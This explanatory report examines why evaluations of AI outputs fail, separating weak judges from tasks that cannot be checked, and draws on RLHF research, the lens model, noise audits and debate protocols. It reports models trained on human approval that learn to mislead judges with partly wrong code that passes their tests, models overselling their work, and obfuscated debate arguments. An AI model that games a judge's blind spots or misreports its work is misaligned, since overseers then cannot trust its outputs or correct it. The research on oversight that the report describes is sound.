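# Weak judges or unverifiable tasks: telling apart two causes of failed AI oversight

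## Two reasons an evaluation can fail

Developers train and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely by judging their outputs. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and both often fail to tell good outputs from bad ones. This can happen because the judge lacks knowledge, time or care, or because the task has no answer that anyone can check. Both causes lead to wrong or conflicting verdicts, so they look alike in the data, but they need different remedies.

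*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge AI safety research. Experienced researchers ranked proposals that an AI model had written, and two of them, called R1 and R2 in the published summary, disagreed about a set of three. R1 put proposal A first because she thought it was the simplest, most basic first step. It would check directly whether jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules) leave traces. R2 found A unoriginal and preferred proposal C, citing research that jailbroken models sometimes lie. R1 said she had not seen the relevant papers. After talking it over, they agreed to disagree. R1 ended up giving A and C equal scores, with A still nominally first, and R2 kept C slightly ahead.

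Nobody can say whether one of them made a mistake. The researchers had ninety minutes to rate five such sets on their own, and a reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. With a free week, R1 might have found that somebody had already done A. Or both might have read everything and still disagreed, because she cares more about foundations and he cares more about novelty. The results of projects A and C might have helped, but both were only proposals.

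### Where judgements enter

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some outputs more than others, so it requires a way to judge outputs. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often judge an output by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on it. For other work, developers have relied on people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a sample of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developers then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

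Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards in this procedure. The true reward is whether the output is correct. Experts without a time limit can usually establish this, but they are too expensive for large-scale training. The human reward is one person's hurried judgment of the output. The proxy reward is the reward model's imitation of that judgment, and developers train on it even though they want the true reward.

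Ground truth is the fact that makes a judgement right or wrong, whether or not anyone knows it. An answer key is the set of recorded answers that researchers score judgements against, and it can be wrong. Baig and colleagues write that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth on the hardest tasks, and that people's disagreements then make it unclear what the ground truth should be. Under the definitions used here, human judgement supplies only the answer key in such cases.

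Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI judges. One common method has an AI judge score an answer on each criterion in a rubric, then combines the scores into a single reward. This extends training to open-ended work, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes AI judging as the dominant way of evaluating models and cites studies in which single judges favoured answers for their position or length and gave results that varied from one run to the next.

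Decisions about safety also rest on judgement. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. At the end of each round, somebody must use all that research to estimate the probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can safely measure this by releasing the model where it could do serious harm and watching what happens, so somebody has to judge how much can be learned from indirect tests, and whether ten papers that share an assumption count as ten pieces of evidence or closer to one.

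This is why researchers are interested in scalable oversight, methods meant to let judges supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than the judges. In debate, for example, two AI agents argue over an output, and the judge may only need to rule on the one point that decides the dispute.

### Four causes

A *weak judge* makes mistakes that a better informed, more skilled or more careful judge would avoid. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models for this weakness. The researchers reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and planted a methodological flaw in a minimally edited copy of each, so they knew which version was sounder. They then asked the models to pick the sounder version, showing each pair in both orders. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9%. The models' choices depended heavily on the order of presentation, and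 they favoured flawed designs that looked more specific or more conventional.

An *out-of-reach item* has a correct answer that no available judge can establish with acceptable effort or expense. For example, the question of how well a given safety technique will work on AI systems that do not exist yet will have a correct answer. Researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues often disagreed because they had different expectations about such questions.

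Other items, called *indeterminate items*, have no single correct answer. An *ambiguous item* can be read in more than one way. In the same study, some disagreements arose because both researchers found a proposal's text confusing, or because it was unclear how far a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. An *item that depends on differing values* can be clear and still divide people. Two researchers may agree on how important, feasible and novel a proposal is but rank it differently because they weigh those qualities differently. Better wording can remove ambiguity but not a disagreement over values.

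One failure can have several of these causes. R1 may have been a weak judge of proposal A's originality, since she did not know the literature. Neither reviewer could know which project would have taught the field more. How much originality should count is a matter of values. Even when flaws are planted, the judge may not be responsible for every error. Ebadian and colleagues had people check a sample of their items and estimated that 86% of the full set are valid. A flawless judge would presumably lose some points on the rest, so part of Opus 5's shortfall may be due to invalid items.

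### Fuzzy tasks and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues sort tasks along two scales. The first runs from crisp to fuzzy and comes from "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", a November 2024 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. The second scale runs from easy to hard to supervise. A task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the outputs is systematically flawed.

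A task can be fuzzy and still easy to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a picture of a bus. Hardly anyone could specify precisely what makes a picture one of a bus, but people recognise buses easily, and their labels make a good training signal. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same class. Some people argue that training on more and more checkable tasks will also improve models on uncheckable ones, and models' skill at writing seems to support this. But if writing is fuzzy and easy to supervise, models could have learned it directly from human feedback, and their skill is no evidence about tasks where that feedback is misleading.

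Their example of a fuzzy task that is also hard to supervise comes from the history of physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up. A task can also be crisp but hard for people to judge. Wen and colleagues gave students with programming experience ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. A full set of tests determined the answer for every program, but the students were wrong about 31% of the time, even before any training that might have made the programs more deceptive.

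Neither scale separates a weak judge from an uncheckable task. The LessWrong post *Benchmarking Real Work* points out that a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether anyone has reached a clear goal. The first problem makes an item indeterminate, while the second may put it out of reach. "Hard to supervise" is just as broad, since it covers both arguments that no human could follow and tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily but a layperson cannot. Sandwiching experiments use this gap between experts and laypeople by having experts score what non-experts accepted. The aether could be described as a case of weak judges or of an uncheckable task, because physicists in 1880 were more confident than their evidence allowed and also could not yet run the decisive experiment. What counts as out of reach therefore depends on the date, the judge and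 the judge's tools. For this reason, several researchers propose to measure verifiability directly, as how reliably and easily stated judges with stated aids can tell a correct output from an incorrect one.

### What each diagnosis recommends

A weak judge can be improved. Bowkis and colleagues list careful selection and training, interfaces that make an AI agent point out its important decisions, adversarial review, and structured deliberation such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. More time and information can also help. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these measures will be enough for the hardest research tasks, because human judgement is limited however well it is supported, so they look to scalable oversight to break hard judgements into easier ones.

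An uncheckable task needs a different fix, depending on why it can't be checked. If the question is ambiguous, someone has to rewrite it. If people's values differ, someone has to state how much weight each value gets or decide whose preferences should count. If the answer is out of reach, it may be possible to wait for the outcome or to use a task whose outcome is already known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on finished research projects whose results came out too late for the agents to have learned them in training. This suits experimental work better than theory. Joe Carlsmith argues in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary empirical science, but that "humans think about it" is a comparatively weak test of conceptual research.

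Developers can also train a model on a related task that they can check and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it can then design good new ones. But nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over unless they can evaluate the new tests. If none of these options works, the honest course is to abstain, which means keeping the item out of the training data and recording that nobody knows the answer.

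A wrong diagnosis does harm in either direction. Suppose a task can't be checked, but a developer blames weak judges. The developer pays for training and longer sessions, the judges learn to apply the same conventions, and their agreement goes up, which makes it look as though accuracy has gone up too. A model trained on those labels learns the conventions, and at worst, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, a safety assessment survives extensive human checking and is still catastrophically wrong. One reply to the LessWrong summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* holds that they overstate this danger. It argues that people will know AI-written research contains hidden flaws and will discount it, so millions of AI-written papers might influence them only as much as thousands of human ones would. The loss would then be mostly in productivity. That is plausible, but to discount sensibly,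 people need some idea of which work nobody can check, and those who have misdiagnosed the task don't have it.

The opposite mistake is to give up oversight that was available. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small models on school mathematics, rewarding answers that an AI judge accepted without seeing a solution. The judge came to accept nearly everything, while the models' accuracy stayed at about one in five. Larger judges and judges built on other companies' models accepted many of the same wrong answers. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer first, it rejected almost all the wrong ones. Without that test, an observer who had no answer key might have concluded that AI judges cannot check such work at all.

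Correctly attributing a failed evaluation to a weak judge doesn't establish how the judge is weak. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tried Zhou's remedy on a task that the judge could not solve, and the outcomes got worse. The remedy could not supply knowledge the judge lacked. It had worked earlier on a judge that knew the mathematics but was swayed by the answer it was shown.

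### Why blind spots matter more than averages

Bowkis and colleagues explain that a judge who misses one error in ten can miss a much larger share once developers train a model on the judge's approval. Suppose a model makes a hundred errors, of which the judge always catches ninety and never catches ten. Training penalises the ninety, so the model stops making them. The other ten receive full reward, so they remain, and the model may come to make more like them. The judge now misses every remaining error, even though its ability hasn't changed.

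Wen and colleagues observed something close to this in 2024, with small models that are now long out of date. Judges had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage and ten to check a program. After the models were trained on proxies for human approval, judges approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, while correctness barely changed. On items that the models got wrong both before and after training, judges accepted the wrong output more often after training, by about 24 points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The time limits and the pool of questions were the same before and after, so the change came from the outputs.

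The mechanism is clearest in the programs. Judges typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the judges devised. The researchers had in effect built that blind spot into the reward, but they found the same pattern on the questions, where they used reward models trained on real human judgements. All these judges were weak in the strict sense, since people working without a time limit had already settled the correct answers. The experiment therefore didn't test items whose answers are out of reach, where the same pressure would operate with no answer key to reveal it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports from experience that more recent models oversell their work and play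 down its problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

However, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. Both findings can be true, because the effect of a judge's errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. If the errors are random, no particular kind of bad output is consistently rewarded, so the model learns nothing from them. But a judge who always misses the same kind of mistake teaches the model to make it. Training on one judge's verdicts can therefore be much safer than training on another's, even when both have the same error rate.

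## Statistical models that divide error between judge and task

Psychologists were trying to divide errors of judgement between the judge and the task decades before anyone trained an AI model on human ratings. Much of their work uses Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge can't directly observe what she wants to know and views it through a "lens" of cues instead. A pathologist, for example, can't see how long a patient will live, so she relies on cues such as features of a biopsy slide. She can go wrong because the cues are only loosely related to the outcome, or because she uses them badly.

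### The lens model equation

In 1964 Hursch, Hammond and Hursch turned this idea into an equation, and Tucker gave it the form that researchers still use. To apply it, a researcher needs a set of cases with known outcomes, the cues for each case and the judge's estimate for each case. She then fits two linear regressions. One finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the outcome. The other finds the weighted sum of the same cues that best predicts the judge's estimates. The equation connects them:

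r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

All the terms are correlations, so a value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

- r_a is *achievement*, the correlation between the judge's estimates and the actual outcomes.
- R_e is the *predictability of the environment*, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcome.
- R_s is the judge's *consistency*, or how closely her estimates follow the weighted sum that describes her best.
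- G is *matching*, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when the judge weights the cues as the world does.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is above zero when the judge picks up something real that the regressions miss, such as a cue nobody recorded.

Suppose a judge weights the cues perfectly and picks up nothing else, so that G = 1 and C = 0. Her achievement is then R_e times R_s. She scores 0.54 if the task is hard to predict (R_e = 0.6) and she is consistent (R_s = 0.9), but also if the task is predictable (R_e = 0.9) and she is erratic (R_s = 0.6). The score alone can't distinguish these cases, though they call for different remedies. Perfect consistency would raise her score to 0.90 in the second case but only to 0.60 in the first, because the task's low predictability limits it.

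### What researchers have measured

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements. (The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) Mean achievement was 0.55. Mean predictability was 0.79 and mean consistency 0.80, so on average the task's unpredictability and the judge's inconsistency lowered achievement by about the same amount. Mean matching was 0.81, and C averaged only 0.05.

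Predictability explained less than matching or consistency about why people succeeded on some tasks and failed on others. Achievement correlated at 0.77 with matching, 0.52 with consistency and 0.40 with predictability. About four in five of the tasks came from laboratory studies, so this pattern may not hold elsewhere. In the field studies, judges were more consistent when the outcome was more predictable. An unpredictable task may therefore make a judge less consistent, in which case consistency and predictability are less separate than they look in the equation.

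Researchers can easily isolate the effect of a judge's inconsistency by replacing her with the regression that describes her, which applies her own weights the same way every time. The regression's expected achievement is G times R_e, which averaged 0.64, against 0.55 for the people themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that people learned best when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcome. Telling them only how each case had turned out had no detectable benefit. Experts applied their own rules more consistently than novices once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks, but they didn't weight the cues better or achieve more.

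Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, compared fields using only studies in which judges got no feedback during the task. Mean achievement was 0.22 in psychology, 0.39 in education, 0.40 in medicine and 0.50 in business. Predictability was nearly the same in all four, between 0.67 and 0.71, but matching was 0.38 in psychology and at least 0.61 elsewhere. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that achievement was low in psychology because the judges weighted the cues badly, since their tasks were about as predictable as those in medicine.

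Four of the psychology studies give reason to doubt this. In them, judges predicted violence by 33 to 40 patients or prison inmates, and the researchers recorded 17 to 19 cues. A regression with that many cues and so few cases fits well by chance. Even if the cues were random numbers, R_e would be about 0.7. Unless the researchers corrected for this, violence may have been close to unpredictable from those cues. The "right" weights would then have been mostly noise, and no judge could have matched them.

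Some outcomes in these studies were themselves judgements. In one study, 13 physicians rated the severity of heart failure, and the researchers scored them against a single physician's opinion. R_e therefore measures how predictable that physician's opinion is. The researchers had what this report calls an answer key, but not necessarily the ground truth.

Weather forecasting gives a cleaner result because the actual weather is known afterwards. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found much greater differences between tasks than between forecasters. According to figures listed by Kaufmann and colleagues, the forecasts of two experts and two students correlated at 0.96 with actual temperatures, but at only 0.71 to 0.74 with actual precipitation. The forecasters also did about as well as a linear regression. When different people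 and a formula all reach roughly the same limit, the limit probably comes from the task, or at least from the information available.

### Where expertise develops

The lens model takes the judge's skill as given, but other researchers have tried to explain why skill develops on some tasks but not others. By the early 1990s, decision researchers had found that experts made flawed decisions, while cognitive scientists had found them superior to novices in almost every respect. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that both accounts were correct but incomplete, because competence also depends on the task.

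According to Shanteau, experts tend to do well when they judge things that don't change, and when problems are repetitive, fairly predictable and can be broken into parts. It also helps if they get feedback, have objective methods of analysis and decision aids, and work where people expect some errors. They tend to do badly when they judge human behaviour or changing situations, when every case is unique, and when experts disagree about what they are judging. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters were among those who performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, so it makes more sense to assess expertise by task than by profession.

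Shanteau's features don't by themselves separate a weak judge from an uncheckable task. Unpredictability limits every judge, but a lack of feedback can keep a judge weak on a task she could have learned. The features also tend to occur together, so it is hard to know which one is responsible.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, distinguish the judge from the task. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition is often right. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert has had an adequate chance to learn them through long practice and quick, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

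Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers interviewed them about specific incidents and identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Traders who pick stocks fail the first condition, since any public information that predicted a stock's price would already have changed it. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding may fail only the second. There may be signs that the structure is about to collapse, but they have never had the chance to learn them. In this report's terms, the traders face an out-of-reach item and the firefighters are weak judges.

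Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often felt that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands and infected them, which seemed to confirm his intuition.

It isn't always clear which condition has failed. Kahneman and Klein discuss Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which experts predicted distant events no better than newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible because history is too complex to forecast that far ahead. That may be right, but the result would be the same if the world were somewhat predictable and the experts had never received useful feedback. Kahneman and Klein themselves describe feedback on long-range forecasts as delayed, sparse and ambiguous. The experts' failure therefore isn't enough to show that nobody could succeed.

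It is easier to show that better judgements were possible. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in about half of the studies, and the clinicians in only eight. When a formula is more accurate with the same information, the judges must not have made full use of it. Often the judges' problem was inconsistency. In a study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and a regression model of each clinician was almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinician it imitated. But the formulas were often wrong too. On such tasks, weak cues and the judges' unreliable use of them both contribute to the errors.

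Kahneman and Klein still had different hunches about how often intuition is unskilled. When organisations resisted formal methods, Kahneman usually saw an obstacle to overcome, whereas Klein saw a reason to doubt the methods. They also had different experts in mind. Kahneman thought of the analyst who understands a company well and wrongly believes this qualifies her to say whether its shares are cheap. Klein thought of engineers and forecasters who know where their competence ends.

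Kahneman's and Klein's research traditions also measure expertise differently, which affects who counts as a weak judge. Kahneman's tradition compares experts with the best possible use of the information, while Klein's compares them with the best people in the profession. A clinician who outperforms every colleague but loses to a formula is an expert by Klein's standard and suboptimal by Kahneman's. Still, they describe their sharpest differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident pseudo-experts humbled, and Klein recoils at the word "bias".

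### Bias and noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, further divide the judge's share of the error into bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the scatter around that average. If a group of judges always estimates two years too high, they have a bias of two years and no noise. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise.

Noise has several sources. *Level noise* arises because some judges are harsher overall than others. *Pattern noise* arises because judges react differently to particular cases; for example, one is hard on repeat offenders and another is lenient towards accomplices. *Occasion noise* arises because the same judge might decide the same case differently on another day.

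The main example in *Noise* is a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges each sentenced the same sixteen hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was 7.0 years.

| Component | What it measures | Size (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| System noise | All variation in sentences for the same case | 3.4 years |
| Level noise | Differences in judges' average severity | 2.4 years |
| Pattern noise | Judges' differing reactions to particular cases | 2.4 years |
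| Occasion noise | The same judge on different days | Not measured separately; part of pattern noise |
| Bias | Average distance from the correct sentence | Unknown; no correct sentence to compare with |

The squares add up, so 2.4² + 2.4² is about 3.4². Two judges picked at random would differ by an average of 3.8 years over the same defendant. One judge's sentences averaged 5.0 years, two years below the overall mean. In a case where the average sentence was 3.7 years, her severity alone would therefore predict a sentence of 1.7 years. She gave 4 years, so her pattern error for that case was 2.3 years.

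Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat the average sentence as the just one, though they acknowledge that it may not be. A judge who departs from it may be correcting an injustice. The reviewer for Prospect asks why anyone should call this variation noise, and what the signal is. The objection has force here because judges who thought prison should mainly rehabilitate gave shorter sentences than those who wanted to deter crime or keep criminals off the streets. Part of the level noise therefore looks like a difference in values, which would mean that these items are indeterminate rather than that the judges are weak. The principle that a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on who hears the case is a reason for courts to adopt a common rule, but it doesn't show that any particular judge made a mistake.

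Occasion noise is better evidence of a weak judge, because differences in values don't usually explain why one person answers the same question in two ways. At a major US wine competition, experts who tasted the same wines twice gave only 18% of them the same score both times. But someone guessing at an unanswerable question would also give inconsistent answers.

Bail decisions are more informative, because it can later be checked whether a released defendant returned to court. Sendhil Mullainathan's team trained a model on 758,027 such decisions, using information the judges also had. By their calculation, courts following the model could have reduced crime by up to 24% while jailing the same number of people. System noise made up a third of the variance in the judges' decisions, and 79% of that noise was pattern noise. So the judges differed more in whom they considered risky than in how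 strict they were, and the comparison with the model suggests that many of them misjudged which defendants were risky.

In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to the answer keys of AI tests. They had several people label each question and found that noise in the labels could shift estimates of human performance by almost 10% and ChatGPT's by more than 4%. They first define pattern noise as the variation between questions in the average label, but point out that if everyone agreed that 60 of 100 statements were plausible and 40 were not, this would give 0.49 when it should give zero. Their replacement measures how much the spread of labels varies from question to question. It correctly gives zero in that example, but it would also wrongly give zero for a test on which people split evenly over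 every question.

Judges can also fail without any bias or noise. *Noise* calls the remaining limit *objective ignorance*. It consists of facts nobody could know yet, such as whether a new employee will get a supportive boss, and facts somebody could have found out but didn't. Executives typically guess that the candidate they prefer out of two will turn out better 75% to 85% of the time. In a review of studies, the judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with later performance, which corresponds to picking the better candidate 59% of the time.

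The book attributes all of this ignorance to the task, even when information is missing because the judge didn't look for it carefully. That is reasonable if the aim is to know how far to trust a prediction, but not if the aim is to fix the problem. A recruiter who didn't call the references is a weak judge, and she can be more careful next time. If the missing fact was too expensive to find, or still lay in the future, she could not have verified the item.

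### What the split depends on

The lens model has the same difficulty, because R_e measures how well the cues the researcher recorded predict an outcome. Suppose two independent cues contribute equally to an outcome and together determine it completely, and a judge reads both perfectly. A researcher who recorded only one cue would calculate R_e = 0.71 and R_s = 0.71. The judge would appear inconsistent and the outcome unpredictable, even though she was right every time. Only the value of C, which would be 1, would indicate otherwise.

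This seems to happen in practice, in a milder form. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean C of 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when the researchers supplied them. They infer that the judges who found their own cues were using information the researchers had left out. A low R_e is therefore a reason to look for more information before declaring a task impossible.

R_s can also mislead, because a judge who consistently follows a complicated rule will look inconsistent if a weighted sum describes that rule poorly. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* proposes modelling the process by which people use cues, instead of fitting one fixed set of weights to their answers. A simpler way to check consistency is to show the judge the same case twice.

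AI judges can easily rate the same case several times. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites evidence that language models often label data more consistently than people do. But a judge can make the same mistake every time, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures consistency and correctness separately. The researchers had two small AI judges rate 300 answers three times each and compared the scores with those of nine people.

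An item that is hard for one kind of judge may be easy for another. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) split judgements of text summaries into easy and hard at the median difficulty, once for people and once for AI judges. About 23% were easy for people and hard for the AI judges. If the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated, the figure would be 25%. People's success on those items suggests that the items were checkable and the AI judges were weak.

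All estimates of R_e require outcomes, which may arrive late or only for some cases. In the bail data, nobody could observe whether the 26% of defendants who stayed in jail would have fled. Many of the outputs that AI judges evaluate have no recorded outcome, so some researchers fit models to the verdicts alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) separates the effects of the item, the judge and the test conditions in this way. To assess one judge, it estimates the item's effect from the other judges' verdicts, so a mistake that the whole panel shares will look like a property of the item.

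## What complexity theory says about tasks that cannot be checked

Lens models and noise audits estimate a task's difficulty from judgements that people have already made. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, a theorist instead describes a judge with limited resources and works out which answers that judge could check.

The aether example showed that whether a task is unverifiable depends on the judge and the judge's tools as well as the task. Complexity theorists add that it also depends on the protocol, the rules by which the judge gets help. A judge may be unable to answer a question alone, but answer it easily when the helper has a rival with a reason to expose mistakes.

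Complexity theory also deals with infinite families of questions. For any single yes-or-no question, a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer immediately, even if nobody knows which. Theorists can therefore prove that a kind of task is too hard for a kind of judge to check, but they cannot prove this of a particular case, such as the two researchers' dispute over a jailbreak proposal.

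### Certificates

Theorists usually model the judge as an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that such a judge can solve unaided. The class NP consists of the problems for which every true "yes" has a *certificate*, a short piece of extra information that lets the judge confirm it. No certificate can make the judge accept a false "yes". For example, a factor of a large number can take extremely long to find, but the judge can check one with a single division.

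*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares these complexity classes to levels of difficulty in training AI. People can do some tasks themselves, so a model can learn by imitating them. People can't do other tasks, such as controlling a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but they can recognize a good backflip.

When a reviewer reports a fault, the fault itself is a certificate that an expert can check, but a report of no faults has no obvious certificate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) discusses AI models that draft laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, and an expert can tell whether any given passage is sound. If a reviewer reports that passage 612 is faulty, the expert can check the claim by reading that passage.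 If the reviewer reports that no passage is faulty, she can't confirm it by reading only a small part of the contract. She could sample 100 passages at random, but if exactly one of the 1,000 is faulty, she has a 90% chance of missing it.

The same goes for an AI reviewer. A judge can confirm a real problem that the reviewer finds, but if the reviewer finds nothing, the judge can't easily tell whether the work is sound or the reviewer missed something.

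Still, a claim may have a certificate even if none is obvious. Mathematicians have found fast ways to confirm that a number is prime, though doing so seems to require trying every possible factor. A programmer can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification and have a computer check the proof. So when judges can't confirm that a piece of work is sound, perhaps nobody has thought of the right certificate yet.

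### Interaction and debate

A judge who can ask questions can check more than one who only reads. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to her, and somebody claims that they are different colours. She puts them behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. If the balls are the same colour, the other person can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, she can be nearly certain that the colours differ.

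In an *interactive proof*, a polynomial-time judge questions a single all-powerful but untrusted prover. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

Shamir's method requires a full mathematical description of the computation that the judge wants to check. Nobody has such a description of human judgement. An expert can say whether a passage is sound, but nobody can write down the rule she uses. Theorists use the word *oracle* for a source of answers that they can consult but not look inside, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult one. For example, if a single AI model vouches for all 1,000 passages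 in the contract, no questioning can replace reading them, because the model could lie about one passage and tell the truth about the rest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation that consults an oracle.

A second model with a reason to prove the first one wrong can name the faulty passage, and then one reading is enough. That is the idea behind debate. In the version by Irving and colleagues, two AI agents state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. They proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom the right answer wins, provided that both debaters play optimally. The proof treats a debate between Alice and Bob as a formula:

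∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements in order, and H is the judge's verdict, where 1 means Alice wins. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another statement, and so on until the judge rules in her favour. If the debate stops after x₀, the formula describes NP, because Alice's one statement is a certificate. By an older theorem, any problem in PSPACE can be written in the longer form if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question.

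One of their examples is a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She has to give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 95 up to 500 and 73 above it, so she must lie about at least one half. Suppose she claims 74 for the upper half. Bob challenges that count, and she has to split the upper half again. There are 37 primes between 501 and 750 and 36 between 751 and 1,000, but she claims 37 for both. After about ten rounds only one number is left, and Alice is claiming, for example, that 899 is prime. The judge finds that it is 29 × 31, and Bob wins.

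The judge has only done some addition and checked one number. For a limit with 100 digits, the debate would take about 330 rounds, although nobody could list all those primes. Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth from the start, because Bob then has no false count to point to.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large software change might go much the same way. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function to defend it, and the critic disputes one call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge looks up the version without having to understand the rest of the code.

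Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an AI judge saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge named the digit correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 74% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. Because the judge was the same in both cases, the improvement came from the debate protocol.

Part of this picture rests on conjecture. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, and nobody had proved even that PSPACE is larger than P. If P equalled PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could solve alone every problem that debate can settle. Hardly any theorist expects this, but nobody has proved that debate lets a judge with limited computing time settle more problems. The contract example avoids this weakness because the number of passages an expert must read would be the same even if P equalled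 NP.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Optimal play is a demanding requirement. In the prime debate, Bob has to be able to count the primes himself to know which half contains Alice's lie. Irving and colleagues recognised that debate depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that debate often failed in trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They called this an *obfuscated argument* and gave a recipe for making one.

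Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a related statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these would prove F. Because F is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. But if her opponent, Bob, can't tell whether A is true, he doesn't know which one to attack. Alice then supports each of the two claims with two more, built in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and 1,023 of them are true. A judge who examines one at random will catch Alice about once in a thousand debates.

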